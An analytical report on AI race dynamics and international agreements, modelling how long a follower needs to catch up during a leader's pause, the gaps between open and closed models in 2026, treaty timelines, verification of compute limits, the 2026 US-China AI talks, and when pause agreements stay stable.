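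Better safety techniques can also lead a developer to take a risk it would otherwise have avoided. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, warns that spreading these techniques may not always reduce existential risk, because selfish actors accept riskier gambles than would be good for humanity. For example, a developer might refuse to launch at a 25% risk of catastrophe but go ahead at 15%. A shared technique that lowered the risk from 25% to 15% would then make a catastrophe more likely, because the developer would not have launched without it. This matters less if the developer is in a race and would have launched anyway.

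### How long a follower needs to catch up

Bostrom (2026) finds one kind of pause relatively attractive, in which a leader uses up its advantage to take extra precautions. This pause needs no treaty or regulator, and it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates how long such a pause could last.

Suppose the follower is a distance G behind the leader in capability. Its own research adds a units of capability each month, and diffusion closes a share δ of the remaining distance. When the leader stops, the distance therefore shrinks by a + δG per month. The follower's own research continues as before, but diffusion fades because there is less and less left to copy. If the distance was G₀ when the leader stopped, then after t months it is

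G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ.

Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time:

T* = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a.

Here u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. If the follower had been keeping pace until then, it was moving at a + δG₀ per month, so the gap in months was G₀/(a + δG₀). Dividing the catch-up time by the gap leaves an expression that depends only on u:

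T*/gap = (1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u.

If the gap is six months and the catch-up time is twelve months, the ratio of catch-up time to gap is 2, and u is about 3.9. Diffusion then supplies u/(1 + u), or about 80%, of the follower's progress.

One unit of capability here is the progress the leader made in a month at its old pace. The follower starts six units behind and at first gains one unit per month, 0.2 from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion. If it kept up that pace, it would draw level after six months. But it increasingly has to make its own discoveries, so after six months it is still 1.9 units behind and needs another six months to catch up.

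The 80% is only as reliable as its two inputs, which Gan takes from the AI Futures Project. The project judged that the gap was four to eight months and the catch-up time roughly twelve months. With the same catch-up time, the share of diffusion would be 94% for a four-month gap and 58% for an eight-month gap. In Gan's full model, where computing power grows and better AI speeds up research, the share is 81% for a six-month gap.

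### How slowly a leader can go

A leader can also slow down without stopping. If it advances at a steady speed ν, the distance G changes by ν − a − δG each month and moves towards (ν − a)/δ. The follower never overtakes if ν is at least a, the speed at which the follower would advance on its own research alone. If ν is lower, the follower eventually overtakes unless the leader finishes first.

In the worked example, that is about a fifth of the leader's old speed. If the leader slowed to a tenth of its old speed, the follower would overtake it after about 16 months. At half speed the leader would stay ahead, but the distance would shrink towards 2.2 units. The catch-up time would fall from 12 months towards 6.8, so the leader would have much less time if it later needed to stop completely.

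In the full model, the leader can slow down even more without losing its lead. At the same level of capability and on the same date, the follower's own research moves at about 13% of the leader's full speed. Gan also assumes that a developer needs four times the computing power to double its speed. The leader can therefore stay ahead with only 0.86% of its computing power in capability research, compared with 50% at full speed. If it cuts that share to 0.5%, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

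What the leader gains from a pause depends on what the follower does afterwards. In Gan's scenario, the leader's own development at full speed has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the danger ends as soon as one country finishes, the chance is 80% when both race, and a 12-month pause by the leader, with more safety research, reduces it to 29%. But if the danger lasts until both have finished, the same pause reduces it only from 99% to 94%.

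In the second case, sharing safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe after the pause from 94% to 47% if the follower adopts half of the leader's progress on safety. These percentages depend on the assumed danger, but they show why a leader might want a careless rival to use its safety methods even while it keeps its other work secret.

### Two effects of diffusion

Whether diffusion makes a pause less damaging to the leader depends on what else is held constant. In Gan's full model, a follower that is six months behind and keeping pace with the leader needs 12 months to catch up once the leader stops if it gets 81% of its progress from diffusion, 9.1 months if it gets 61%, and 7.6 months if it gets 41%. A follower that does all its own research needs six months, or 4.4 if it also has as much computing power as the leader. For a given gap, a pause therefore harms the leader less when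 its rival depends on copying.

A leader deciding whether to publish faces a different comparison, because its rival keeps its researchers and computers either way. If the follower's own research stays the same and the rate of diffusion halves, the catch-up time in the full model rises from 12 months to 14.9. The simple formula gives about 16.3 months because it leaves out how the follower's research accelerates as it catches up. Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter raises the catch-up time to 13.5 months. Gan treats this slower research as a rough stand-in for hardware restrictions, and slower diffusion as a stand-in for better security. The model does not include the cost of either measure.

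A leader may therefore benefit from its rival's dependence on copying and still have good reason to protect its work. It also gains more by protecting it early. Suppose the leader in the worked example halves diffusion, then continues at full speed for a year before stopping. Under the simple formula, the gap grows from six months to about nine during that year, and the catch-up time rises to 21 months. With a lead time of only a few months, the leader would get little more than the immediate gain.

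### Gaps measured in 2026

Most evidence on real gaps comes from comparing models on tests. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capability index. In May 2026 it reported that since January the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. The gap was eight points on the index, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier version of the comparison had put the gap at three months and seven points.

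The measured gap between open and closed models depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares them on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models trail by four to six months on public benchmarks, but by eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions are not available online. One possible reason is that developers train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which would make their models look better than they are. If so, the public benchmarks understate how far behind open models are.

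*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) uses a gap of about seven months between the United States and China, a figure that also comes from Epoch AI. The August estimate cited at the start was about four months. With diffusion at 80%, the simple formula makes the catch-up time twice the gap, so it would be about eight months using the August estimate and about fourteen using Finke's figure.

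The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber capabilities, which include finding and exploiting software flaws. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) matches open-weight models with earlier closed models that perform about as well, and counts the months between their releases. The gap was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, one of AISI's two testing methods was a set of 70 tasks, ranging from non-technical work to expert challenges. On these, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber gap slightly higher, at six to seven months.

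Gaps between released models are an imperfect guide to the balance between states. A developer may have a much stronger unreleased model, which a state might use in secret. How far open-weight models trail closed ones can also differ from how far Chinese models trail American ones. Chinese companies make some of the best open-weight models, but a company can keep its best work closed.

None of these studies measures diffusion directly. A follower six months behind might be copying most of what it knows or nothing at all. If the leader stopped, the follower would need about twelve months to catch up in the first case but only six in the second. To distinguish the two cases, researchers would need to see how the follower's progress changed when the leader stopped or became more secretive. Until then, estimates of the catch-up time will rest largely on judgement.

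### Why developers publish

*Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) uses a game to explain why developers publish their work even though it can help their rivals. In the game, each developer cares about its position relative to its strongest competitor. Publishing brings a developer outside contributions, a better reputation and easier recruitment, but its competitors can use the work too. A developer should publish if it gains more than its strongest competitor does.

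Suppose the leader has 100 points, the second developer 95 and the third 70, and any of them gains 4 points by publishing. If the leader publishes and its work gives the second developer 10 points, the leader goes from 5 points ahead to 1 point behind. The third developer's work would give the leader much less, perhaps 1 point, because the leader already knows most of it. By publishing, the third developer would reduce its deficit from 30 points to 27. Developers that are well behind therefore have more reason to publish than those at the front.

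Mladenovic and colleagues apply the model to countries as well as companies, and it partly fits what has happened. The two recent open-weight models that AISI highlighted, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, are both Chinese, while the strongest models in its tests have consistently been closed. Under the model, a Chinese government that wants to close the gap has a motive to favour open weights. But this pattern does not establish that motive, because the model counts only scientific progress and leaves out revenue and political influence.

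Companies also have commercial reasons to publish. In his 2017 paper, Bostrom points out that talented researchers prefer employers who let them publish, because publishing builds their reputations. A company can also give its software away and earn money from technical support. Governments sometimes add incentives. Mladenovic and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act exempts open-source developers from some requirements, which reduces their costs.

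When followers publish their AI models, a leader has less to lose by slowing down, because it could download a rival's model if the rival overtook it. Gan's model leaves out this effect because it only allows diffusion from the leader to the follower. A government should still be careful about relying on rivals to keep publishing. A developer that publishes because it is behind loses much of its reason to do so once it is ahead, and could withhold its next model just when the former leader needed it.

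### Shared research and joint restraint

Open research looks better if rivals slow down together. When research is secret, each side has to worry that the other has found a better algorithm and could use it to break out of an agreement. If both sides share their methods, neither has that advantage, and they differ mainly in computing power and data. Bostrom thinks governments can control computing power to some extent, and inspectors can count chips more easily than they can find secret algorithms.

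Sharing also reduces the disadvantage of coming second. Bostrom argues that developers have less reason to put speed before safety if they expect to share fully in the benefits of AI no matter who builds it first. In the RAND game, if first place is worth 10 and the cost of acceleration is 1, sharing would end the prisoner's dilemma if it raised the value of second place above 5. At 6, both countries can hold back, but each still needs to be at least 80% confident that the other will.

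The same openness could make an agreement harder to maintain. Anyone can use published methods, including companies and states that have not signed, and Bostrom expects a larger pool of competitors to find it harder to avoid a race. If the agreement breaks down, whoever was ahead will also have a smaller lead to protect them. The parties could avoid some of this by sharing research only with each other, but each would have to trust the other not to leak it.

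Lead time affects how much a state loses by publishing now. Bostrom suggests that if advanced AI is far off, most of what developers publish today would spread by the final stage even if they kept it secret. For example, if diffusion closes 13% of the remaining distance each month, a follower copies half of a secret in about five months, 80% in a year and 99% in three years. A secret would therefore still have some value at the end of a one-year lead time, but almost none at the end of a four-year one.

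This seems to favour publishing freely now and becoming more secretive about capability research later, while continuing to share safety techniques. But a government with this plan has to know when the final stage is near, and current forecasts differ by more than twenty years. Its rivals would also have less reason to trust it because, as Bostrom points out, a state that can stop sharing whenever it likes has not credibly promised to share the benefits of advanced AI.

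## Reaching an international agreement in time

A promise to share research or slow down is more credible once rivals have signed an agreement and can check that everyone keeps to it. To get that far, governments must first agree on what the danger is, and their leaders must give negotiators a mandate. The negotiators then settle the terms and how to verify compliance, national authorities ratify the text, and inspectors start work.

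Some of the work on an agreement can be done before leaders are willing to sign anything. Researchers can draft terms and develop ways to monitor AI chips, governments can list the data centres on their own territory, and agencies can train inspectors. But only leaders can give a mandate to negotiate, and ratification has to wait for a final text.

Preparing early could greatly shorten the time needed to reach a working agreement. In a hypothetical schedule that begins once leaders are willing, it takes 3 months to agree on a mandate, 12 to negotiate the terms, 24 to develop verification methods, 9 to ratify the agreement and 6 to train inspectors. Done one after another, these steps take 54 months. If the verification methods and inspectors are ready beforehand, and a finished draft lets negotiators settle the terms in 4 months, the total falls to 16 months. If transformative AI were two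 years away, only the second schedule would produce a working agreement in time.

Partly for this reason, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, and consider a halt the only acceptable answer to the risk of extinction. They concede that the political will for a halt does not exist, but want measures ready for when it does.

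### How long earlier treaties took

Four treaties took between about 6 and 29 years to go from first proposal to entry into force. The Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibited nuclear tests everywhere except underground, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) was meant to stop more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention banned a class of weapons, and the Montreal Protocol restricted chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

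| Treaty | First proposal | Signature | Entry into force | From proposal to force | From signature to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban | 1954, by India | August 1963 | October 1963 | About 9 years | 2 months |
| Non-Proliferation | 1958, by Ireland | July 1968 | March 1970 | About 11 years | 20 months |
| Chemical Weapons | 1968, at the Geneva disarmament talks | January 1993 | April 1997 | About 29 years | 51 months |
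| Montreal Protocol | 1983, by Nordic countries | September 1987 | January 1989 | About 6 years | 15 months |

The starting dates are partly a matter of choice. Counting from 1980, when a working group on chemical weapons began, would shorten that total to 17 years.

Treaty durations and AI lead time also have different starting points, so we can't directly compare a nine-year treaty with a two-year forecast. The treaty figures include long periods in which no major power was trying hard to reach agreement, whereas lead time runs from today. If we counted an AI agreement the same way as the treaties, its starting point would be no later than 2009, when Shulman discussed arms control for AI. The table also leaves out every proposal that failed. The chemical weapons negotiators had no date after which a ban would be useless, and governments that expect such a date might work faster or give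 up.

A more comparable interval begins with the event that made governments take the danger seriously. The test ban came into force twelve months after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The Montreal Protocol came into force about three and a half years after the report of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in May 1985, and the NPT more than five years after China's first nuclear test in October 1964. If transformative AI arrives in 2027, as the AI Futures Project thinks likely, only an agreement completed as quickly as the test ban would be in time.

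A treaty can also enter into force well before it binds the countries that matter. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, notes that India, Pakistan, Israel, Brazil and South Africa refused to sign the NPT, that West Germany ratified it only in 1975, and that France and China stayed outside for decades.

### Why inspections are hard to agree on

Most arms races never lead to a treaty. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) find this puzzling because two states could in principle negotiate the outcome an arms race would produce and avoid paying for the weapons. The usual explanation is that each state fears the other will cheat in secret. But a state can remove that fear by allowing its rival to inspect it, so Coe and Vaynman ask why states so rarely do.

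Their answer is that inspectors learn too much. Inspectors who visit a military base to confirm that it holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. An agreement has to make each side's behaviour visible enough to reassure the other without making either side too vulnerable, and sometimes no level of inspection does both.

In their model, state B can arm in secret and state A can respond with war or an arms build-up of its own. If A relies only on its own intelligence, an agreement is possible when

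δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that A detects it if it has not yet succeeded. S is what the two states save by avoiding conflict, and the most A can offer B for complying. G is what B gains from its new weapons, compared with being caught and punished. k is the cost of arming for one period, and δ is how much the next period counts relative to this one.

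Suppose δ is 0.9, S is 1, G is 6 and k is 0.1. If secret arming has a 10% chance of success per period, A needs about a 43% chance of detecting it. At 15%, A needs a 75% chance of detection, and at 20% even perfect detection is not enough. Faster AI progress would have a similar effect, because a cheating state could finish sooner.

A can improve its chances of detection by sending inspectors. But if what the inspectors learn makes attacking B more profitable, A needs a better deal to remain peaceful, which leaves less of S to reward B. In the example, if inspections raise A's payoff from attacking by 0.4, B's reward can be at most 0.6, and the required chance of detection rises from 43% to 79%. If inspections raise that payoff by more than about 0.5, no agreement is possible.

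Coe and Vaynman find that fear of what inspections would reveal hindered arms control in three arms races that account for almost 40% of all the world's arming in the past two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use the findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, even though it had no weapons programme left to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that could have exposed its military weakness, while France insisted on them because it wanted proof that Germany remained weaker. The great powers did limit battleships, which spies could count without anyone's permission. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each superpower could monitor by itself.

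The test ban fits this account. In early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year to check for underground tests, and the Soviet Union offered two or three. The treaty they signed that summer left underground tests legal and banned only the kinds of test that each side could detect from outside the other's territory.

### Where AI falls

How much an inspection exposes depends partly on the technology. Political scientists have compared 24 military technologies by their distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and their integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use them. High integration makes inspections more dangerous because inspectors see more than the weapons they came to check.

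| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreement possible with limited inspections |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: agreement needs intrusive inspections, which states can often accept | Drones, cyber weapons and space systems: agreements almost never emerge |

AI as a whole belongs in the bottom right-hand corner. The same model can find flaws in a bank's software for the bank to repair or for an attacker to exploit, and armed forces use AI for many purposes besides weapons. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, reaches a similar judgement by a different method, rating AI as less favourable to coordination than successful arms control cases on most of eight dimensions. These ratings are qualitative, so we can't use them to estimate how much longer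 an AI agreement would take.

Inspectors could verify an agreement more easily if it restricted computing power regardless of the AI's purpose. They would then have to tell large training runs from small ones, and training from ordinary use, rather than military AI from civilian AI. Scher and colleagues consider this practical because the most advanced AI requires thousands of expensive, specialised chips.

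That makes AI hardware more like nuclear technology on the first dimension, but changes little on the second. A large data centre may serve hospitals, banks and an intelligence agency on the same day, so inspectors could learn a lot that has nothing to do with the agreement. Restrictions on research into better algorithms would still be harder to check than limits on chips.

A technology can also become more integrated over time. Early satellites had few uses, mainly surveillance and science. Space systems later spread through the armed forces and the economy, and the superpowers failed to agree on limits to anti-satellite weapons. If AI follows the same course, inspections will reveal more the longer governments wait.

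### Bargaining early or late

The usual argument for early talks is that states accept fair terms more readily when they don't know who will benefit. In the RAND payoffs from earlier, first place is worth 10 and second place 2. If an agreement would be worth 7 to each country, and each thinks it has an even chance of winning the race, each expects 6 from racing and prefers the agreement. If it later becomes clear that one country has a 90% chance of winning, that country expects 9.2 from racing and rejects the equal deal. The two could still divide the combined 14 as 10 and 4, because the other country expects only 2.8 from a race, but the weaker country would have to sign a treaty that confirmed its inferiority.

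Uncertainty can also prevent an agreement. If each country thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 7.6, and no division of 14 can satisfy both. Both sides showed signs of such optimism in 2026. Asia Times reported that Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

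Scher and colleagues warn that the longer governments wait, the more likely chips are to spread too widely to monitor easily, or AI systems are to speed up AI research too quickly for an agreement to keep pace.

The opposing view is that leaders don't make painful concessions over a danger they can't see. The history of the nuclear treaties mostly supports this. By mid-1961, Cameron writes, President Kennedy was considering a deal in which West Germany would give up any nuclear ambitions and the Soviet Union would guarantee Western rights in Berlin, but his administration would not confront the West Germans. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, abandoned confrontation and Kennedy faced the German question only after the Cuban missile crisis. Only three countries had tested nuclear weapons when Ireland made its early proposal against their spread, but five had done so by the time the Non-Proliferation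 Treaty (NPT) opened for signature.

Early agreement has worked where states had little to give up. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 banned military bases on a continent that nobody had yet armed. It also lets each party inspect the others' stations freely, which the parties could accept because they had few military secrets to protect there.

Early work sped up agreement even where the decisive concessions came late. American, British and Soviet negotiators finished the nuclear test ban in under two weeks in July 1963, but diplomats had been discussing a ban since 1958, and the United States and Britain had proposed a draft of a partial ban in 1962. Cameron adds that, over years of diplomacy, American officials gradually learned that Moscow shared many of their fears, including the fear that other countries would get the bomb.

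These cases suggest that governments should prepare early, even if they expect to sign late. But the cases are a biased sample because they leave out crises that produced no treaty. With AI, there may also be less time between the first frightening event and the decisive one. A government that waits for an AI equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis is betting that the warning will come at least a year before transformative AI, and that it will make rivals cautious instead of pushing them to race.

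### Terms and exits in recent proposals

In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China lead a coalition and are the first members of its executive council. The agreement's main limits apply to the total number of calculations used to train a model. Training with more than 10²⁴ calculations is illegal, training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ requires approval and monitoring, and training with fewer than 10²² is unrestricted. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, so developers could not legally train another model on that scale.

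Anyone who owns chips with more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. At roughly 10¹⁵ calculations per second each, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the amount of training computation that would be illegal, but only a week to reach the amount that would require approval. The chip limit would therefore make it slow to train a banned model in secret, but it wouldn't prevent small unapproved training runs.

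These limits would provide less safety if governments adopted them later. Suppose better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of capability by two-thirds each year. After three years, a model trained with 10²⁴ calculations would be as capable as one trained with 2.7 × 10²⁵ today, almost seven times what DeepSeek-R1 used. Scher and colleagues therefore propose restricting research on algorithms too and allowing the council to change the thresholds.

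They acknowledge that the agreement would mean giving up some benefits of AI and the American lead, and that inspections could leak sensitive information. It would also need to include more than the two main powers. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that an agreement between the United States and China alone would probably last a couple of years before the next developer caught up.

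Finke assumes similar limits on computing power but focuses on how those limits end. In Finke's scenario, China and the members of NATO sign the agreement and stay in it mainly because they fear for their reputations. None of the earlier treaties Finke surveys contains criteria for ending the whole agreement, and most cover only the withdrawal of individual states.

Scher and colleagues would lift their proposed restrictions only when, among other things, experts agree that methods for controlling superintelligence work. Finke points out that governments may not want to leave that decision to experts, who could weigh unemployment against extinction differently or tolerate more risk than governments would. A fixed end date is easier to verify, but companies could spend the last months preparing to race.

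Finke therefore recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation works out the conditions for raising the limits. A state could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. This notice period is based on the fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far, so if a country outside the agreement started to build one, the signatories would have time to leave and stay ahead. Only about 28% of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had notice periods of four months or less.

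Finke's design helps a government with little lead time by postponing one of the hardest arguments until after the agreement is signed. Scher and colleagues save time by writing the text in advance and proposing to introduce it in stages. The two approaches could be combined, although a state may hesitate to accept strict limits before it knows what conditions would end them.

### The time that verification needs

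The methods inspectors could use soonest also reveal the most. Scher and colleagues propose giving inspectors continuing physical access to the chips at first, while the coalition develops tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips that could check how they are used with fewer visits. Governments would look for existing chips using sales records, electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers and surprise inspections.

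New mechanisms would also take time to spread. Suppose engineers need two years to develop one that works only in new chips, every chip made after that includes it, and the world's stock of AI chips doubles each year with none retired. Half the stock would have the mechanism three years after development began, three quarters after four and 88% after five. A device that technicians could attach to existing chips would avoid this delay, but would still need development and testing.

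A short lead time therefore worsens the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe. States with ten years could wait for monitoring methods that reveal little beyond compliance, but states with two would probably have to let foreign inspectors into their most sensitive data centres or accept a weaker agreement. Finke mentions a stronger form of enforcement, in which the parties collectively hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and any of them can stop development by withholding its key. This would also need special infrastructure, so it is of little use to governments that start late.

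### The US-China talks of 2026

The United States and China held three summits between May and November 2026. They have agreed to talk about AI risks but have announced no negotiations on limits.

The first step towards an agreement came in May, during President Trump's visit to Beijing. Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry, said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Two months later, few details had emerged (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). Concern about AI had risen in both countries since April, when Anthropic released Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities to carry out cyberattacks.

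Chow also quoted Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat in Beijing, who argued that talks would help the United States understand China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. Chu meant this as a reason for Washington to take part, but it would also give Beijing a reason to reveal as little as possible, which is the difficulty Coe and Vaynman describe.

Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September produced written commitments from both governments. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

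The White House fact sheet, quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), has almost the same terms on AI. It calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, and states that both sides agreed to use that term, but the English version of the Chinese text still calls it AI. Neither text defines an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. A hotline could still be useful in a crisis, and *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reported that some experts valued the working groups even though the summit brought no major breakthrough.

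Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, soon wrote on X that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". This was one official's comment and not part of the agreed terms, but it suggests that Washington did not regard the dialogue as a first step towards a treaty.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for more coordination on AI safety risks and said that AI should always remain under human control. It presents this as Xi's position and reports no agreement on military AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation.

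Bessent made the claim of a military agreement, telling CNBC the next day that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision made with AI. He added that neither side would launch a major military operation without human involvement, AsiaOne reported. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed that neither government had explained how this would work. Even if both leaders meant it, such a rule would govern the use of AI in war but not the pace of its development. It would also be hard to verify, because an outside observer can't easily tell whether a person or a machine made a decision.

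Competition continued alongside the talks. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have tariffs to settle.

Between May and November, the two governments moved from agreeing to talk to setting a date for an exchange of views. In the hypothetical schedule, even well-prepared governments need 16 months to begin inspections after their leaders become willing to negotiate. If the leaders became willing in Miami, inspections would begin in April 2028, later than the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher to exist.

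## How long an agreement can hold

An agreement that takes effect in time still has to last. In Gan's scenario, if the danger ends once one country finishes, a one-year joint pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 27%, and a two-year pause cuts it to 7%. If the danger lasts until both countries finish, the chance of catastrophe is still 79% with a two-year pause.

Aschenbrenner objected that breakout is too easy for any such pause to survive. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he pointed to the temptation to cheat and the fear that a rival would.

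Aschenbrenner thought an AI agreement would resemble a ban on all nuclear warheads, which would have been unstable because a few hidden bombs could have been decisive. Under the nuclear limits of the 1980s, by contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of warheads, so a secret crash programme to build more would not have let either dominate the other.

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (2005, first published in 1960) that cheating matters more when both sides have few weapons, especially if science is advancing quickly and unevenly. He suggested that Americans took the first Soviet satellite calmly because they already had so many weapons that no single achievement could upset the balance.

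### When breakout pays

The objection depends on how decisive a lead of a few months would be, whether a side that cheated could gain that lead before its rival noticed and responded, and whether the prize outweighs the danger of restarting the race. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* identifies a risk threshold above which the prize does not outweigh that danger. Above it, a treaty needs no punishments, although each side still needs assurance that the other will comply.

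Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, put these conditions into one inequality. Let U be the value of winning the race, where keeping the agreement is worth 1 and both defeat and catastrophe are worth 0. Let p be the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and q the chance that the first state to cheat wins if there is no catastrophe. The agreement is stable if

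U × (1 − p) × q < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement (U = 1.5) and the risk of catastrophe (p) is 10%, a government is better off cheating only if its chance of winning (q) is above 74%. Fast detection keeps q near 50%, because the rival restarts before the cheat has gained much. If U is 2, the threshold falls to 56%, though a 33% risk of catastrophe would raise it to about 75%. When p is above 1 − 1/U, which is 33% if U is 1.5 and 50% if U is 2, a government is worse off cheating even if it is certain to win.

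Counting defeat as no better than catastrophe makes the agreement look somewhat more stable than it is. Aarne and Petrie concede that a state would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. If defeat were worth 0.3, the 74% threshold would fall to 68%.

Aschenbrenner in effect assumes that q is close to 100%. The inequality shows what follows if he is right, but it can't show how q depends on the time available or the quality of inspection.

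### Gan's agreement game

Gan accepts much of the objection, assuming in the model that a country does better by breaking out than by complying, as long as nobody catches it in time. The leader and the follower each choose to pause or secretly advance, with the following payoffs before the cost of monitoring.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
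| **Leader advances** | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

These payoffs come from valuing survival at 1 for each country and full strategic control at another 4. The countries share control equally unless one breaks out successfully. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. Mutual restraint is therefore worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 to the country that breaks out.

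Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Monitoring has an intensity m, the average number of times per month that it would expose a breakout. If the response window is w months, the chance of exposing a breakout in time is 1 − e^(−mw). The other country then restarts its own programme, and both get the racing payoff of 1.0. Complying is at least as good as cheating if

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)] = 0.383.

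The quantity ξ measures how tempting a breakout is. With a response window of 12 months, the rate of findings, m, has to be at least 0.032 per month, or one every 31 months on average. The chance of catching a breakout in time is then only 32%, but this is enough to deter a country because it would gain 0.7 from a successful breakout and lose 1.5 from a failed one.

Countries will also accept monitoring only if it takes away no more than they gain by cooperating. In the example, monitoring at intensity m reduces each country's payoff by 27 × m, while cooperating instead of racing raises it by 1.5. Neither country will therefore accept an m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. At that intensity, monitoring deters a breakout only if the response window is at least 0.383/(1.5/27), or about 6.89 months. Gan calls this the critical window.

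A 32% chance of detection would not reassure a government that doubted that its rival was rational, since a rival that cheated anyway would go undetected 68% of the time. Raising the chance to 90% would take six times as much monitoring and cost each country 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement.

The threat to restart must also be credible. It is credible here because a country that discovers a breakout gets 1.0 by racing and only 0.6 by waiting. Schelling saw the same expectation in the informal pause in nuclear testing that began in 1958. The United States had no right to inspect Soviet sites, but each side could expect the other to resume if it did. The pause lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. The United States followed within weeks, and the short Soviet head start was not decisive.

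Meeting all these conditions makes an agreement possible, but mutual racing remains an equilibrium. Two governments that expect each other to cheat will still race.

### Why the response window shrinks

While both countries comply with the agreement, neither country's best AI improves, so the visible gap between them stays the same. But both keep adding chips to serve customers. In Gan's example, computing power doubles every six months, but research capacity doubles only once a year because extra chips bring diminishing returns.

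A follower that breaks out of the agreement after two years has 16 times as many chips as at the start and can do its own research four times as fast. In the simple catch-up formula, that speedup cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to about five. Gan's full model gives 5.74 months.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Cost to each country | Payoff after that cost |
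|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The agreement holds until month 18.9, when the window reaches 6.89 months. Monitoring could still deter a breakout at month 24, but each country would then get 0.70, less than the 1.0 it would get from racing.

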